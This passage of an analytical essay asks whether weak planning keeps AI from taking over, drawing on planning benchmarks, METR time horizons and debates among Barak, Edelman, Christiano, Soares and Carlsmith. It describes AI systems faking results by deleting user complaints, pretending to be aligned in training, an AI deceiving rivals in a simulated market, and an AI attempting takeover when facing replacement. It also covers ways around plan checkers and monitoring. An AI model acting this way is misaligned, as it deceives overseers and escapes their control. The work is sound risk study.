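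DeepSeek R1's heuristic for Blocksworld adds one point for each misplaced block, plus two for every block on top of it. In the five-block problem above, the goal specifies positions for b1, b4 and b3, which contribute 9, 5 and 3 points, for a total of 17. That is too high, since 12 actions are enough. But moving b5 to the table lowers the total to 11, so the search continues in the right direction. An inaccurate heuristic can waste time, but it cannot produce an invalid plan, because the search program considers only legal actions.

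DeepSeek R1's heuristics solved 373 of 720 new problems, many of them much larger than the training problems. The standard heuristic solved 243 in the same planner. The best of six established heuristics in Fast Downward, a planner written in a much faster programming language, solved 324. The experiments cost about $7 in total. Most of the improvement over the standard heuristic came from Blocksworld, Spanner and Transport. In Floortile, R1's heuristics solved only 4 problems, compared with 10 for the standard heuristic.

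Gestrin and Seipp (2026), in *LLM-Evolved Domain-Independent Heuristics for Symbolic AI Planning*, went further and looked for heuristics that work in any domain. Their program used language models to rewrite existing heuristics, tested the new versions, and started the next round from the best. After 320 rounds, which cost between $16 and $33, the best heuristic solved more problems in unfamiliar domains than any heuristic researchers had designed by hand. Language models can therefore improve planning tools as well as use them.

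These results show that a system can plan even if the model inside it cannot, at least on formal problems. This matters more for mid-range models than for the very best, which now rival classical planners without tools. DeepSeek V4 Flash gained 15 points from its tools, while Llama 4 Scout, a much weaker model, solved none of Laule and colleagues' problems with the same tools because it could almost never write a valid file.

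### The planning overhang

Some people who worry about takeover draw a more alarming conclusion. They once expected AI systems to have goals from the start and to become capable gradually, so early systems would plan badly and people would have time to learn from the failures. Instead, developers first built models that could plan and forecast fairly well but did not seem to pursue goals of their own. If someone later builds a system that does pursue goals, it will not need to be a good planner, because it can use these models to plan. This available ability is called a planning overhang, by analogy with a hardware overhang, in which a new program can immediately use a large amount of existing computing power.

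One program can borrow planning ability from another, as GPT-4 did when it used a classical planner. But an overhang builds up only while the ability goes unused, and developers have been connecting models to tools since at least 2023. Agents that pursue goals set by their users already plan and carry out long software tasks, so people can observe much of the change as it happens. A sudden jump is still possible if a system develops goals that nobody intended. It would start with the best planning tools then available, so we could not count on a period of clumsy, harmless attempts to pursue them.

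The overhang argument omits the fact that solvers need a complete formal model of the problem. Nobody has such a model of politics or war. A PDDL file for a coup would need an action such as "persuade the general", with a fixed list of preconditions and effects. In reality the effect depends on what the general believes and wants, and the general may lie about both. A planner's guarantee covers only the world the file describes. Laule and colleagues limit their system to problems in which everything is visible and each action has one certain result, and Jiang and colleagues leave hidden information and multiple agents to future work.

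This is a good reason to doubt that attaching a classical planner would turn a poor strategist into a good one. Solvers could still be useful in a takeover, because routing supplies, scheduling work and dividing up computing power are all formal enough for them. A system could give those tasks to a solver while the model dealt with people. Kambhampati and colleagues also point out that the critics that check plans in their framework can be simulators or human experts, so the problem need not fit into PDDL. They compare this to planning a NASA mission, where each critic can at best certify that it has no objection. Such a system would still depend on the model's own understanding of people, because no existing solver has one.

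### Can checkers keep people in charge?

A system made of separate parts gives people places to intervene. In Kambhampati's design, the system doesn't act on a plan until it passes the hard critics. People approve the rules once for each domain and help to specify each new problem. Developers could add a critic that rejects any plan that disables monitoring or acquires unauthorised computing power. They could also read the plan before the system acts on it.

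However, the checkers in these experiments test whether a plan will work, and a harmful plan can pass that test. Better checking would make such a plan more likely to work. A safety critic can reject only the effects that its model of the world includes. In Carlsmith's example of an AI system that runs an electrical grid, a checker that tracks power lines and voltages would accept a working plan that also locks out the engineers, unless someone had thought to add the engineers' access to the checker's model.

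Developers must also choose to keep people involved. Kambhampati and colleagues deliberately leave them out of the cycle of proposing and criticising plans, because checking every attempt would take too much of their time. Liu and colleagues needed an expert to write the rules in 2023, while Laule and colleagues present the absence of human feedback as an advantage of their 2026 system. Separate checkers could make a system considerably safer if developers enforce their use and the model cannot act without the checkers' approval. But an agent with unrestricted use of a computer could run the same planner and skip the safety critic.

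## Do planning puzzles measure the planning a takeover would need?

Classical planners have solved large Blocksworld problems for decades. One of them, LAMA, cannot read an email, persuade anyone, or detect that someone has moved a block while it is working, and nobody considers it a takeover threat. A high score on planning puzzles is therefore not enough to make a system dangerous. The argument from weak planning depends on a different claim, that a low score is enough to make a system safe.

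### What a puzzle score can show

The same score means different things for different systems. LAMA's score covers nearly everything LAMA can do. Gemini 3.1 Pro can also write software and hold a conversation, so when it matches LAMA's score, that combination of skills deserves more attention than LAMA's score did, although the puzzles test only the planning.

People have seized power many times, so their scores on planning puzzles can help us judge whether a takeover requires a high score. In their 2023 study of language models' planning abilities, Valmeekam, Sreedharan and colleagues gave 50 people one Blocksworld problem each, and 39 (78%) produced a valid plan. GPT-4 solved 34% of PlanBench's small problems and o1-preview solved 98%, so language models probably overtook the average person on such problems in 2024.

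Eleven of the 50 people failed, but we wouldn't conclude that they cannot plan a house move or run a business. Some of them may not have been paying attention. The study did not test people on the obfuscated version, which most of us would find much harder because we could no longer picture the blocks. People would also struggle with the competition problems, since few could write out a 1,438-step plan for an elevator without a mistake. Coups have not required such plans, so for people, at least, a high score on hard puzzles is not necessary for gaining power.

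A low score is more informative if it shows that a model lacks an ability all planning requires. One such ability is predicting what actions will do, and GPT-4 often failed to predict where a list of moves would leave the blocks. In 2023 this failure was better evidence for the sceptic than the more famous planning score, but it is weak evidence about models that now write valid plans of more than a thousand steps.

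### What the puzzles leave out

Because a classical planning problem leaves nothing hidden or to chance, a planner can work out every step in advance and never look up.

Suppose instead that the hand in Blocksworld fails at one action in ten, leaving everything where it was. The six-step plan for the tower of A, B and C then works only 53% of the time, since 0.9⁶ is about 0.53. A planner that checks the result of each step and retries a failed step once succeeds 94% of the time. It needs a policy, a rule that chooses the next action from what the planner has seen so far, more than a fixed list of steps.

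Planning researchers represent this by replacing the certain result of an action with a probability P(s′ | s, a), the chance that action a taken in state s leads to state s′. If the planner also cannot observe the whole state, it must keep a probability for every state it might be in and update these as it learns more. These problems are usually much harder than classical ones, and a good score on the classical version does not show that a model can solve them.

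A bigger difference is that a takeover would consist largely of problems involving opponents. If a rival takes block B off block C every time the planner puts it there, the planner will never finish the tower, however well it searches. To succeed, it would have to distract the rival, bargain with it or hide which tower it is trying to build, and the puzzle allows none of these actions.

### Two abilities behind one score

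Even on planning puzzles, a single score can hide an important weakness. *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning*, from July 2026, tested whether language models have one planning ability or several, using 1,040 questions about problems from 13 planning domains. Some questions asked which actions are legal now, or what state an action would produce. Others asked what could ever become true from the starting state, or which facts must become true at some point in every successful plan.

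To analyze the answers, the researchers used item response theory, which comes from educational testing. In its simplest form, each model has one ability θ and each question has one difficulty b, and the chance of a correct answer is

p = σ(θ − b), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ).

A model whose ability equals a question's difficulty has an even chance of getting it right. The researchers compared this formula with versions that had up to four abilities. The one that best balanced accuracy and simplicity had two, and it multiplied their chances of success:

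p = σ(θ₁ − b₁) × σ(θ₂ − b₂).

If a model has a 90% chance of getting one part of a question right and a 10% chance of getting the other right, it answers the whole question correctly only 9% of the time. A version in which strength in one ability could make up for weakness in the other predicted the answers hardly any better than a version with only one ability.

The researchers call one ability operational reasoning, or judging what is possible now and what will follow from it, and the other structural enumeration, or working out what is possible anywhere in the problem. In the three-block example, a planner uses operational reasoning to see that it can lift C but not A. It uses structural enumeration to see that every successful plan must clear A at some point, because A has to move and C is on top of it.

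Larger models and longer reasoning improved operational reasoning but barely changed structural enumeration. Letting a model keep notes in files as it explored a problem did not help either. On the hardest kind of question, about which actions could ever become possible, models were right about 3% of the time when they had to write the answer themselves. They were right 63% of the time when they only had to answer yes or no, but guessing would be right about half the time.

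In a further experiment, the researchers gave Qwen3.5-27B a complete and correct list of the facts that could become true, and its score on questions about those facts rose from 57% to 70%. When the model had to write a program to produce the list, its score fell to 35%. It correctly answered every question where its program produced the right list. Most failures came from programs that described the problem wrongly or missed some of the possibilities. Similarly, models that translate problems for a classical planner often fail at the translation.

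The study's main limitation is that it tested only open models with at most 27 billion parameters, and the researchers acknowledge that larger ones may behave differently. Still, stronger models also have trouble recognizing impossible goals, which requires knowing what can be reached. A model can score well on some puzzles without this ability. In Spanner, for example, it can pick up every spanner on the way to the gate without knowing which ones it will need.

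Structural enumeration could matter a lot in a takeover, because a system planning one would benefit from knowing whether any route to power avoids the people watching for it, and which obstacles lie on every route. If the best models are also weak at this, as the small ones are, they may be better at carrying a plan forward than at recognizing that it cannot succeed. They would then be less likely to succeed, but might still try.

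### Time horizons

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, measures performance on tasks that look more like work. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, most of the tasks involve software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity. METR pays skilled people to attempt them and averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs an agent on each task six times and fits a curve that relates the agent's chance of success to the time people needed. A standard way to write such a curve is

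p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵝ),

where t is the human time, h is the time horizon and β controls how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is 50%.

In November 2026 Kinniment and colleagues at METR reported that public models had reached horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, up from about an hour in March 2025. They found that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months, compared with about every seven months from 2019 to 2025 (METR 2026). If the faster pace continued, horizons would reach a working year of 2,000 hours in about 22 months, although nobody has shown that the trend will last that long.

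These figures are relevant to planning because METR chooses tasks that can't be split into independent pieces. It counts a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, not as a single thousand-hour task. A typical long task is debugging a complicated system, where each repair reveals a new problem that only someone who remembers the earlier ones can understand. An agent could hardly finish such a task without setting subgoals and revising them. The figures are therefore strong evidence against the claim that language models cannot plan at all, and they concern a kind of planning that the puzzles don't test.

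A 27-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people. Agents are usually several times faster on the tasks they complete, so the figure does not mean that an agent works alone for 27 hours. It also does not mean that the agent is reliable. METR gives the example of GPT-5, which had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that took people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

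Reliability matters for takeover because a failed attempt could expose the system. If β were 1, to take an illustrative value, an agent with a 27-hour horizon would complete a 270-hour task about one time in eleven and reach 99% reliability only on tasks of about 16 minutes. METR has not measured horizons at 99% because that would take many more very short tasks. METR expects those horizons to show a similar trend, so reliable horizons may be much shorter than the headline figure but grow just as fast.

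The exact horizons are also uncertain. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, explains why in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026). METR's earlier set of tasks contained few very long ones, and for many of those it had to guess how long people would take. It estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. The November update added much longer tasks, which should help, but human times for such tasks are still hard to measure.

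*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a reanalysis, found that the doubling time was much more secure than the horizons themselves, changing by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. However, a consistent error in the human times as large as the differences between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, putting the latest one anywhere from about 12 to 62 hours. The reanalysis could not rule out that METR had used stronger people on the harder tasks, which could affect the doubling time too.

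The tasks are cleaner than most real work because they come with clear instructions and a program can check the result. METR has found that agents do worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judge the whole result instead of running an automatic check. It has begun to test judgment more directly. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models designed new tests of AI systems and METR's staff considered none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But METR rates newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing tests, compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier.

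The Star's *How do you measure an AI boom?* (2026) notes that people worried about AI have treated METR's chart as evidence of coming disaster, although it does not measure the chance of a takeover. A plan to gain power would depend heavily on judgment, and no program could check it. The horizons therefore show that models can stay on task through long technical work, which a takeover might well involve, but they are much weaker evidence of how well models can choose a plan.

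### Where long tasks go wrong

A time horizon indicates how often agents fail but not why. Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*, investigated the causes with a set of tests called HORIZON. They took tasks that involved using websites, operating a computer, querying databases or controlling a simulated robot, and gradually lengthened them by inserting subtasks or joining tasks together. Buying wireless headphones for under $200, for instance, takes at least eight actions.

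Across more than 3,100 runs, agents' success held up fairly well at first as tasks got longer, then dropped sharply. The length at which it dropped varied by area. Agents kept working through fairly long database tasks, but adding even a little to web or robot tasks caused many failures.

Wang and colleagues used a language model to sort the failures into seven kinds. As tasks grew longer, planning errors and memory failures came to dominate. In one planning error, an agent moving a database deleted the backup before the data had finished copying. In a memory failure, an agent told never to touch the payment tables later proposed removing one of their indexes, which help a database find records quickly. The instruction was still in the text the agent was working from.

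The study classes 72.5% of failures as risks that arise during a task. This group includes misunderstood instructions, changes in the environment and accumulated mistakes as well as planning errors, so the figure is not the share of planning errors alone. The classification is only roughly reliable. The language model's labels agreed strongly with a person's on 40 failed runs, but two human experts agreed less well with each other.

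Wang and colleagues conclude that larger models alone are unlikely to solve these problems. Their experiments cannot settle that, because they tested GPT-5-mini and Claude 4 Sonnet, which were well behind the best models of late 2026, and did not compare several generations of models on the same tasks. METR's results suggest that later models can handle longer tasks before their performance collapses, but it is unclear how much of that improvement comes from the models themselves. Chen, Wang and Qu (2026), in *The Horizon Gap*, surveyed 1,547 papers on long tasks and found that the software around a model, which handles its memory and recovers from errors, often limits an agent more than the model does. Developers could improve that software without training a better planner.

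An agent with a poor memory can also do harm. If it forgets an order to leave the payment tables alone, it is less likely to carry out a long-term plot but more likely to cause unplanned damage.

Whether agents do better by planning everything in advance or one step at a time depends on the test. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Planning Benchmark*, gave 12 models tasks in 22 fields, and all of them did worse when they had to write the whole plan first. GPT-4o's success rate was 20% for whole plans and 58% for next steps, while GPT-5's rates were 75% and 77%. The earlier finding that agents did worse one step at a time came from a test in which a single illegal action ended the attempt. Sun and colleagues instead showed the model a record of the task so far and asked only for the next one to three actions, so its own early mistakes could not ruin the rest.

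Their results also show that distractions can spoil a plan. When the researchers offered GPT-5 extra tools that looked relevant but were useless, its success rate for whole plans fell from 77% to 55%. When GPT-5 received feedback after each step, the rate fell only from 85% to 79%. A planner working among real people would face many more misleading options.

### When tools fail without warning

The best test so far of revising a plan is *PlanBench-XL* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2026), which comes from a different group than PlanBench. It simulates a shop with 1,665 tools for looking up such things as stock, orders and refunds. The agent cannot see the full list, so it has to search for tools, and it must use the information it gets from one tool to find the next piece. The shortest solutions take five to nine tool calls, but agents typically need about 25 turns.

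Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 77% of the 327 tasks, the most of the ten models tested. DeepSeek V4 Flash solved 63% and GPT-5.4 solved 52%, while a smaller version of GPT-5.4 solved only 3%. The better models tended to search in both directions, working forward from the known facts and backward from the answer. People often solve problems this way, and so do some classical planners.

The researchers then disabled some of the tools by replacing them, always leaving at least one route to the answer. Some replacements gave an error message, some did a related but different job, and others returned nonsense without warning. An agent that asked for the status of a refund might get the answer "tuna". GPT-5.4's success rate fell to around 30% when only one route remained, and to 11% when that route was the longest one. Tools that failed without warning did the most harm, because agents tended to carry the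 bad information into later steps.

When an agent gave a wrong answer, the researchers told it to keep exploring, up to five times, but most models gained less than five percentage points. The failed runs may explain why this helped so little. GPT-5.4 usually began well, then took a step that led nowhere and never made progress again. In 78% of such wrong steps across the models analyzed, the agent had already found a tool that would have moved it forward but chose another, often one it had found more recently.

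This is some of the strongest evidence for the sceptic. In a takeover, the people trying to stop the system would have good reason to arrange failures that gave no warning, such as false records or tools that only appeared to work. A system that keeps trusting a refund status of "tuna" would be easy to mislead. However, the faults in PlanBench-XL are chosen before the agent starts, so they don't adapt to its plans. Real defenders could do more damage, though they would first have to notice that something was wrong. GPT-5.4 is also not the latest model, so its score is a poor guide to how long this weakness will last.

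### Businesses and strategy games

Simulated businesses test whether an agent can stay on course over many decisions. In Vending-Bench, which Andon Labs released in 2025, a model runs a vending machine by emailing suppliers, setting prices and paying a daily fee. Claude 3.5 Sonnet started with $500 and ended with an average of about $2,200, compared with $844 for the one person who tried it. But its results varied widely, and it lost money in one of its five runs. In another failure, the model mistook the daily fee for a crime and tried to report it to the FBI.

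A later version of the test put several models in competition. In February 2026 Andon Labs reported that Claude Opus 4.6, told to do whatever it took to maximize its final balance, persuaded its rivals to fix prices and steered a competitor towards expensive suppliers. These were simple tactics against other AI systems in a simulated market, but they required the model to consider what others would do and to deceive them to its advantage, neither of which is part of Blocksworld.

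The board game Diplomacy comes closer to politics. Seven players negotiate in private, write their orders in secret and reveal them together, and nobody can enforce a promise. In 2022 Meta entered a program called Cicero in an anonymous online league. One part of Cicero predicted the other players' moves and chose Cicero's, and a language model wrote messages to match. Across 40 games, Cicero scored more than twice the human players' average and ranked in the top 10% of those who played more than one game.

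Cicero shows that a system can plan well against people even though its language model does not do the planning. But its success depended on conditions that a takeover would lack. The rules of Diplomacy never change, everyone can see the board, and Cicero had learned to predict players from a large collection of past games. There is no comparable collection of AI takeovers, and people resisting a takeover could change their methods partway through.

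### Which evidence bears most on takeover

The table shows how far each test includes the difficulties that the puzzles leave out.

| Test | Uncertain results | Hidden information | Revising plans | Opponents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld and competition puzzles | No | No | No | No |
| METR's technical tasks | Some | Some | Yes | None that fight back |
| HORIZON | Some | Some | Yes | No |
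| PlanBench-XL | Some tools fail | Most tools are hidden at first | Yes | No |
| Competitive Vending-Bench | Yes | Yes | Yes | Other AI systems |
| Diplomacy | From other players | Rivals' orders and private talks | Yes | People, under fixed rules |

METR's time horizons are the most useful evidence on whether models can carry out a long plan, because they come from difficult tasks and cover many generations of models. They offer little support for the sceptic's view. HORIZON and PlanBench-XL help explain what still goes wrong, and they show that a model with a good average score can perform very poorly once conditions change. There is much less evidence about strategy against opponents. The games suggest that AI systems can manage it in a closed world with known rules, but even complete success at Blocksworld would not show whether they can do so outside one.

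None of these tests requires an agent to pursue a goal for months while hiding it from people who are looking for it, win the cooperation of people who could report it, and recover when its opponents change the rules. A realistic test would be hard to build because it would need skilled human opponents with real freedom to respond, and an agent with enough access to the world to make the contest meaningful. A cautious developer would want to withhold that access. Researchers can test parts of such a plan separately, but *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning* gives a reason to be careful when combining the results, since a system that is strong in one ability may still fail because it lacks another.

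## How far ahead would an AI have to plan to take power?

The argument from weak planning rests on the assumption that an AI would have to plan a takeover, and its strength depends on how well the AI would have to plan. If a takeover needs far more foresight than any human has, the sceptic has a good case even against models that beat classical planners. But if an ambitious politician's foresight is enough, weak planning protects us only until models reach that level.

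### Does long-range foresight pay?

The best case that an AI would have to plan far ahead to take power comes from *AI will change the world, but won't take it over*, a late 2022 essay by the computer scientists Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman. They expect AI to surpass people at software engineering, hacking and parts of science, and they accept for the sake of argument that someone will build an AI that plans over years. But they doubt that such a system would have much of an advantage.

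Their argument depends on a distinction between short-range and long-range goals. Designing a bridge is a short-range goal in their sense, because engineers can test the design before anyone drives over the bridge. Setting a company's strategy for the next decade is a long-range goal, because nobody can be confident the strategy is good until the company has carried it out.

An AI with long-range goals would face people who are more capable than people are today, because they would have short-range AI to write code, find security holes and simulate the effects of decisions. Barak and Edelman therefore argue that humans would lose control only if, in several important fields, AI with long-range goals were far more useful than any AI without them. They imagine a firm run entirely by AI competing with a firm that has AI engineers and a human chief executive, and they see no strong reason to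 expect the all-AI firm to dominate.

Their main reason is that the world is too unpredictable. Sophisticated weather models do much better than simple rules a few days ahead, but their advantage shrinks over longer periods until they do no better than the seasonal average. Suppose, as a simplification, that a small error in measuring today's weather doubles every two days. Measuring a thousand times more precisely would then extend the forecast by only about 20 days, the time it takes an error to double ten times. If politics and business behave in a similar way, an enormous advantage in intelligence would add only a little foresight.

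Barak and Edelman cite Swedish men's scores on the army's entrance tests as support. Chief executives of companies with at least 250 employees scored about 0.85 standard deviations above average, while doctors scored about 1.2 above. They argue that if fast information processing were the key to leadership, leaders would come from the top 0.1%, about three standard deviations above average. This is weak evidence. In the same data, executives' scores rise with company size, from about 0.4 standard deviations above average at the smallest firms, so ability seems to matter somewhat. Companies also choose leaders for their experience and connections, and we can learn little from differences among people about a system outside the human range. Edelman later agreed that this may be the essay's weakest point.

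They also expect long-range AI to be hard to train. If a system gets a reward only after a long series of actions, and each action might lead to a dead end, its chance of reaching the reward shrinks exponentially with the length of the series. LeCun's argument about the chance of an error-free answer has the same form. A chess program can return to an earlier position and try another move, but a system learning to run a real company can't go back and try a different decision.

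Language models have become far better at METR's long tasks since 2022. A program can check the results of these tasks, which makes them short-range in Barak and Edelman's sense. They expected AI to excel at such work, so the improvement weakens their essay's argument less than it might seem to.

### A small lead can be enough

Even when everyone's foresight is limited, one side can see slightly further than the other. In June 1944, Allied forecasters spotted a brief break in the storms over the English Channel that German forecasters missed, and the invasion of Normandy began while several German commanders were away from their posts. A day or two of extra foresight was valuable even though nobody could have forecast the weather for July. But the Allies owed much of that lead to having more weather stations in the Atlantic, and people with good instruments and short-range AI could have a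 similar advantage.

Chess engines also show that a winner can have poor long-range judgment. *Stockfish is not a chess superintelligence (and it doesn't need to be)* describes positions that Stockfish, one of the strongest engines, rates as winning because it has more pieces, though they are draws. Leela Chess Zero, another leading engine, does no better on them. Stockfish still easily beats every human player. Barak and Edelman would answer that in real conflicts the humans have engines too. But they acknowledge in a footnote that teams of a human and an engine used to beat engines alone, until the engines improved so much that the human presumably had nothing to add.

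Vanessa Kosoy, an AI alignment researcher, disputes the comparison with weather in the comments on *AI will change the world, but won’t take it over*. Weather varies within fixed bounds, so the effect of any one day's conditions eventually fades. Wealth and technology can keep growing, and an early advantage in them can last. An organization whose resources grow by 12% a year will have about 70% more after 30 years than one that started with the same amount and grew by 10%, without needing to predict any particular event.

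Barak replied that the predictable part of the future is usually simple, so simple rules capture it about as well as complicated ones. That is a fair defence of his claim about forecasting, but it does little to rule out a takeover, because "gather resources and wait" is a simple rule. An AI that cannot foresee how it might gain control could still collect money, computing power and allies, since these help with almost any goal, and decide how to use them when an opportunity appeared. Even an AI that planned worse than humans could do this.

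The essay has a good answer to this. Ambitious people can follow the same strategy with help from short-range AI, and an AI that plans no better than they do would be one more power-seeker among many. Societies restrain such people with laws, rivals and threats of retaliation, and some of those restraints would work on an AI.

The answer assumes, however, that people can rely on their short-range AI. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher formerly at OpenAI, points out that if AI surpasses humans at most short tasks, people will need AI to catch other AI systems that misbehave. If the AI they use for this also has faulty goals, it may help the misbehaving systems instead. Kosoy adds that even a short-range goal can be hard to specify, because someone has to define what counts as preventing an attack. Barak thinks hacking is a poor example of this, since experts already catalogue and score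 security flaws, and he expects attackers and defenders to keep pace with each other. Kosoy accepts that defence against hacking is easier to specify than most goals, but asks how anyone would verify that defences against a biological attack had no gaps.

Another commenter questions whether long-range AI would need to be far more useful than short-range AI before people adopted it. If its advantage were only as large as the improvement a model gets from 50% more computing power, nearly every company might still choose it unless regulators or public opinion prevented it. Companies may therefore build long-range planners even if Barak and Edelman are right that long-range planning brings modest returns.

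### How far ahead an AI would have to care

An AI's skill at planning far ahead is distinct from whether its goals concern the distant future. Carlsmith treats having long-term goals as a separate condition for takeover, since an AI's goals must extend far enough ahead for it to take power and then use it. If an AI cares only about delivering a cup of coffee within five minutes, taking over the world won't help if it takes longer than that, however well the AI plans.

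If a takeover would take time T and using the power would take a further time U, the AI has to care about what happens at least T + U from now. A more capable AI could presumably take over faster, so a system with fairly short-sighted goals could come to meet this condition as it became more capable.

METR's time horizons measure skill, so a model could have a long time horizon without having any goals beyond its current task.

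| | Cares only about the near future | Cares about the distant future |
|---|---|---|
| Plans well over long periods | Could write a ten-year strategy on request, but has no reason to seize power | Has both the skill and a possible motive |
| Plans badly over long periods | Has neither | Has a possible motive, and might gather resources, wait, or try and fail |

Planning tests can help show which row of this table a system belongs in, but not which column. Carlsmith expects AI to care about the future because people will want it to do things like raise a company's profits over the next year, which requires goals that reach at least that far. He finds this part of the case hazier than the rest. Nobody knows how long T is, and training an AI to care about next year's profits does not obviously give it the concern for the whole future of the universe that the classic arguments often assume.

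Barak and Edelman are more doubtful, because they expect developers to train powerful AI mostly on short-range objectives. Their example is GPT-3, which OpenAI trained to predict the next word. Once a text has repeated "blah" ten times, the next word is very easy to predict. A model trained to maximize its total score over a long text might therefore make a few bad guesses at the start and then write "blah" forever. GPT-3 doesn't do this, because its training rewarded each prediction separately.

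Christiano describes two ways that short-range training could still produce long-range goals. In the first, a company rewards an AI for writing code that gets good results in its first hour of use. The AI learns to fake some of those results, perhaps by deleting users' complaints. Weeks later, the company finds out and trains the AI not to do it. The AI may learn to leave the complaints alone, or it may learn to avoid only the kinds of tampering that people eventually discover. In the latter case, it now cares about what people will find out weeks from now. In the second, an AI that has somehow acquired a long-range goal performs well in training so that training won't change the goal, and its developers can't distinguish it from an AI that only aims to do well at the task.

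In 2022, Christiano guessed that tampering had a 40% chance of becoming a significant problem and that the pretence had a 25% chance of becoming a serious one that resisted simple fixes. Neither route requires the AI to be better than humans at long-range planning. Edelman objected that hiding all the tampering would be very difficult, and that companies would be alarmed by any they noticed. He found the pretence plausible but speculative, and argued that it would refute the essay only if it happened in nearly every powerful system. Christiano replied that even occasional cases would be a problem if developers could not tell which systems were pretending.

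### Does skill at long tasks bring wants with it?

The distinction between skill and motive would be less reassuring if the two tended to develop together. Nate Soares, Yudkowsky's co-author, argued in 2023 that they do. Some people had noticed that language models did not seem to want anything, and asked when those who had predicted goal-driven AI would change their minds. Soares replied that models' apparent lack of wants and their weakness at long tasks, such as large and novel engineering projects, are more or less the same fact.

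Soares uses "want" only to describe behavior. A system wants an outcome in this sense if it brings the outcome about from many starting points and despite many obstacles. A blender does not want to blend apples, but we might start to say it did if it spat out oranges, crawled to the pantry, filled itself with apples and plugged itself in. Long real-world tasks keep producing unforeseen obstacles. A system that changed targets after every setback would never finish such a task, so one that does finish must keep returning to the same target.

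That target may differ from the one the developers intended. Evolution selected humans for having descendants, but humans ended up wanting other things, such as good food and the admiration of friends, and they invented birth control. If an AI has the wrong target and is very good at overcoming obstacles, people who try to switch it off are another obstacle for it to overcome.

If Soares is right, weak planning explains why current models show no visible desire for power. A sceptic therefore cannot treat the two as independent reasons for calm, and both would weaken as models improved at long tasks.

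Christiano objected in the comments that Soares had conflated two kinds of wanting. A language model asked how to achieve X will suggest a way around each obstacle, so it already wants X in Soares's sense. But it will help just as readily with Y if the user asks for that instead. Arguments about takeover also depend on people being unable to control what the AI wants by changing its instructions, and unable to test reliably what it wants, and an AI's skill at long tasks does not establish either of these.

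Soares argued elsewhere that we can't avoid the problem by asking an AI for a complete plan and then carrying it out ourselves. A plan for a series of biology experiments would have to cover every possible result of each one, and would soon become impossibly large, so the AI has to stay involved and respond to what happens. Another commenter suggested asking the AI for only the next step each time. In a six-month project, a person could grade each hour of the AI's work by how promising it looked. The AI might then learn to care about the reviewer's approval rather than the result six months away. The reviewer could also reject good steps that only make sense later, but it is unclear whether the AI would perform much worse overall.

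I think Christiano's distinction is correct. If "wanting" means steering past obstacles, Soares's claim is close to true by definition, and today's agents already want things. If it means having goals that users cannot redirect, nobody has shown that the ability to do longer tasks brings such goals. But Christiano's view doesn't help the sceptic much, because he too expects more powerful systems to be more likely to have goals that users cannot redirect. He thinks that training a system with rewards in many different situations could lead it to want the reward itself. On his account, current models are safe to the extent that people can control what they pursue, and developers have to check that again with each new model, however well it plans.

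### Would the first attempts be clumsy?

Some people find hope in the possibility that the first agents able to endanger humanity may be unusually bad at planning compared with their other skills. Such agents might attempt a takeover and fail publicly, which would warn everyone else. The planning overhang is a reason to doubt this, because a system with faulty goals could borrow good planning from existing models.

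A poor planner would not necessarily make an attempt, though. Carlsmith points out that unless an AI is almost certain to succeed, its decision also depends on how bad failure would be for it and what it could get by peaceful means. Let S be the value of success to the AI, F the value of failure and B the value of its best peaceful alternative. If p is the chance of success, and success is worth more than failure, an attempt is worthwhile only when pS + (1 − p)F > B, which means

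p > (B − F) / (S − F).

With S = 100, B = 40 and F = 0, an attempt is worthwhile for the AI only if its chance of success is above 40%. A poor planner that judges its chances accurately will therefore usually behave. Clumsy attempts would come from systems that overestimate their chances or have little to lose. If developers are about to replace an AI, for instance, B might fall to 5, and a 6% chance would be enough.

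An AI might also make up for poor plans by trying many of them. If it tried a hundred independent plans, each with a 2% chance of success, it would have about an 87% chance of succeeding at least once. But if it tried them one after another, and each failure had a 10% chance of alerting people who then stopped all further attempts, its overall chance would drop to about 17%. Poor planning is therefore a real handicap as long as people notice failures and act on them.

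One commenter on *AI will change the world, but won't take it over* predicted that even if an AI tried to take over, failed and killed people, the result might be only a few days of headlines, a political squabble and a repair of whatever had gone wrong. The commenter compared this to climate change, where decades of evidence have produced slow and often token responses. Edelman answered that nearly all the harm from polluters' emissions falls on others, whereas a company with a misbehaving AI, like one with a dishonest employee, would suffer directly and so have reason to act.

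Edelman's point applies best to small failures, which harm the company running the AI and which the company can trace. It applies less well if the company can stop the visible misbehavior without changing the goal behind it. This is the danger in Christiano's example, where punishing an AI for the tampering people discovered could teach it to be more patient.

People would also have to respond quickly to a failed attempt. At the pace METR has recently measured, time horizons would grow about tenfold within a year. If skill at seizing power improved at a similar rate, a government that took a year to respond would face much better planners than the AI that had failed.

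## Which routes to catastrophe need no planning by the AI?

Humanity could lose control of its future without any AI trying to take control. The argument from weak planning rules this out only by assumption, since its fifth premise is that takeover is the only route to existential catastrophe. But people might hand over so many decisions to AI that they could no longer take them back. They might use AI to carry out a catastrophic plan of their own, or an agent might do enormous damage during an ordinary task.

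None of these cases requires an AI to work out how to seize power. But most of them become more dangerous as AI gets better at long tasks, so weak planning would still give some protection.

### Handing over control

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that economies and governments serve people as well as they do partly because people steer them deliberately, by voting, going on strike and choosing what to buy. It gives more weight to a less visible reason, which is that these systems cannot run without people. Pay for labor has made up about 60% of US GDP for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70%. Shops stock coffee for customers who can pay for it, and most customers can pay because someone needs their work.

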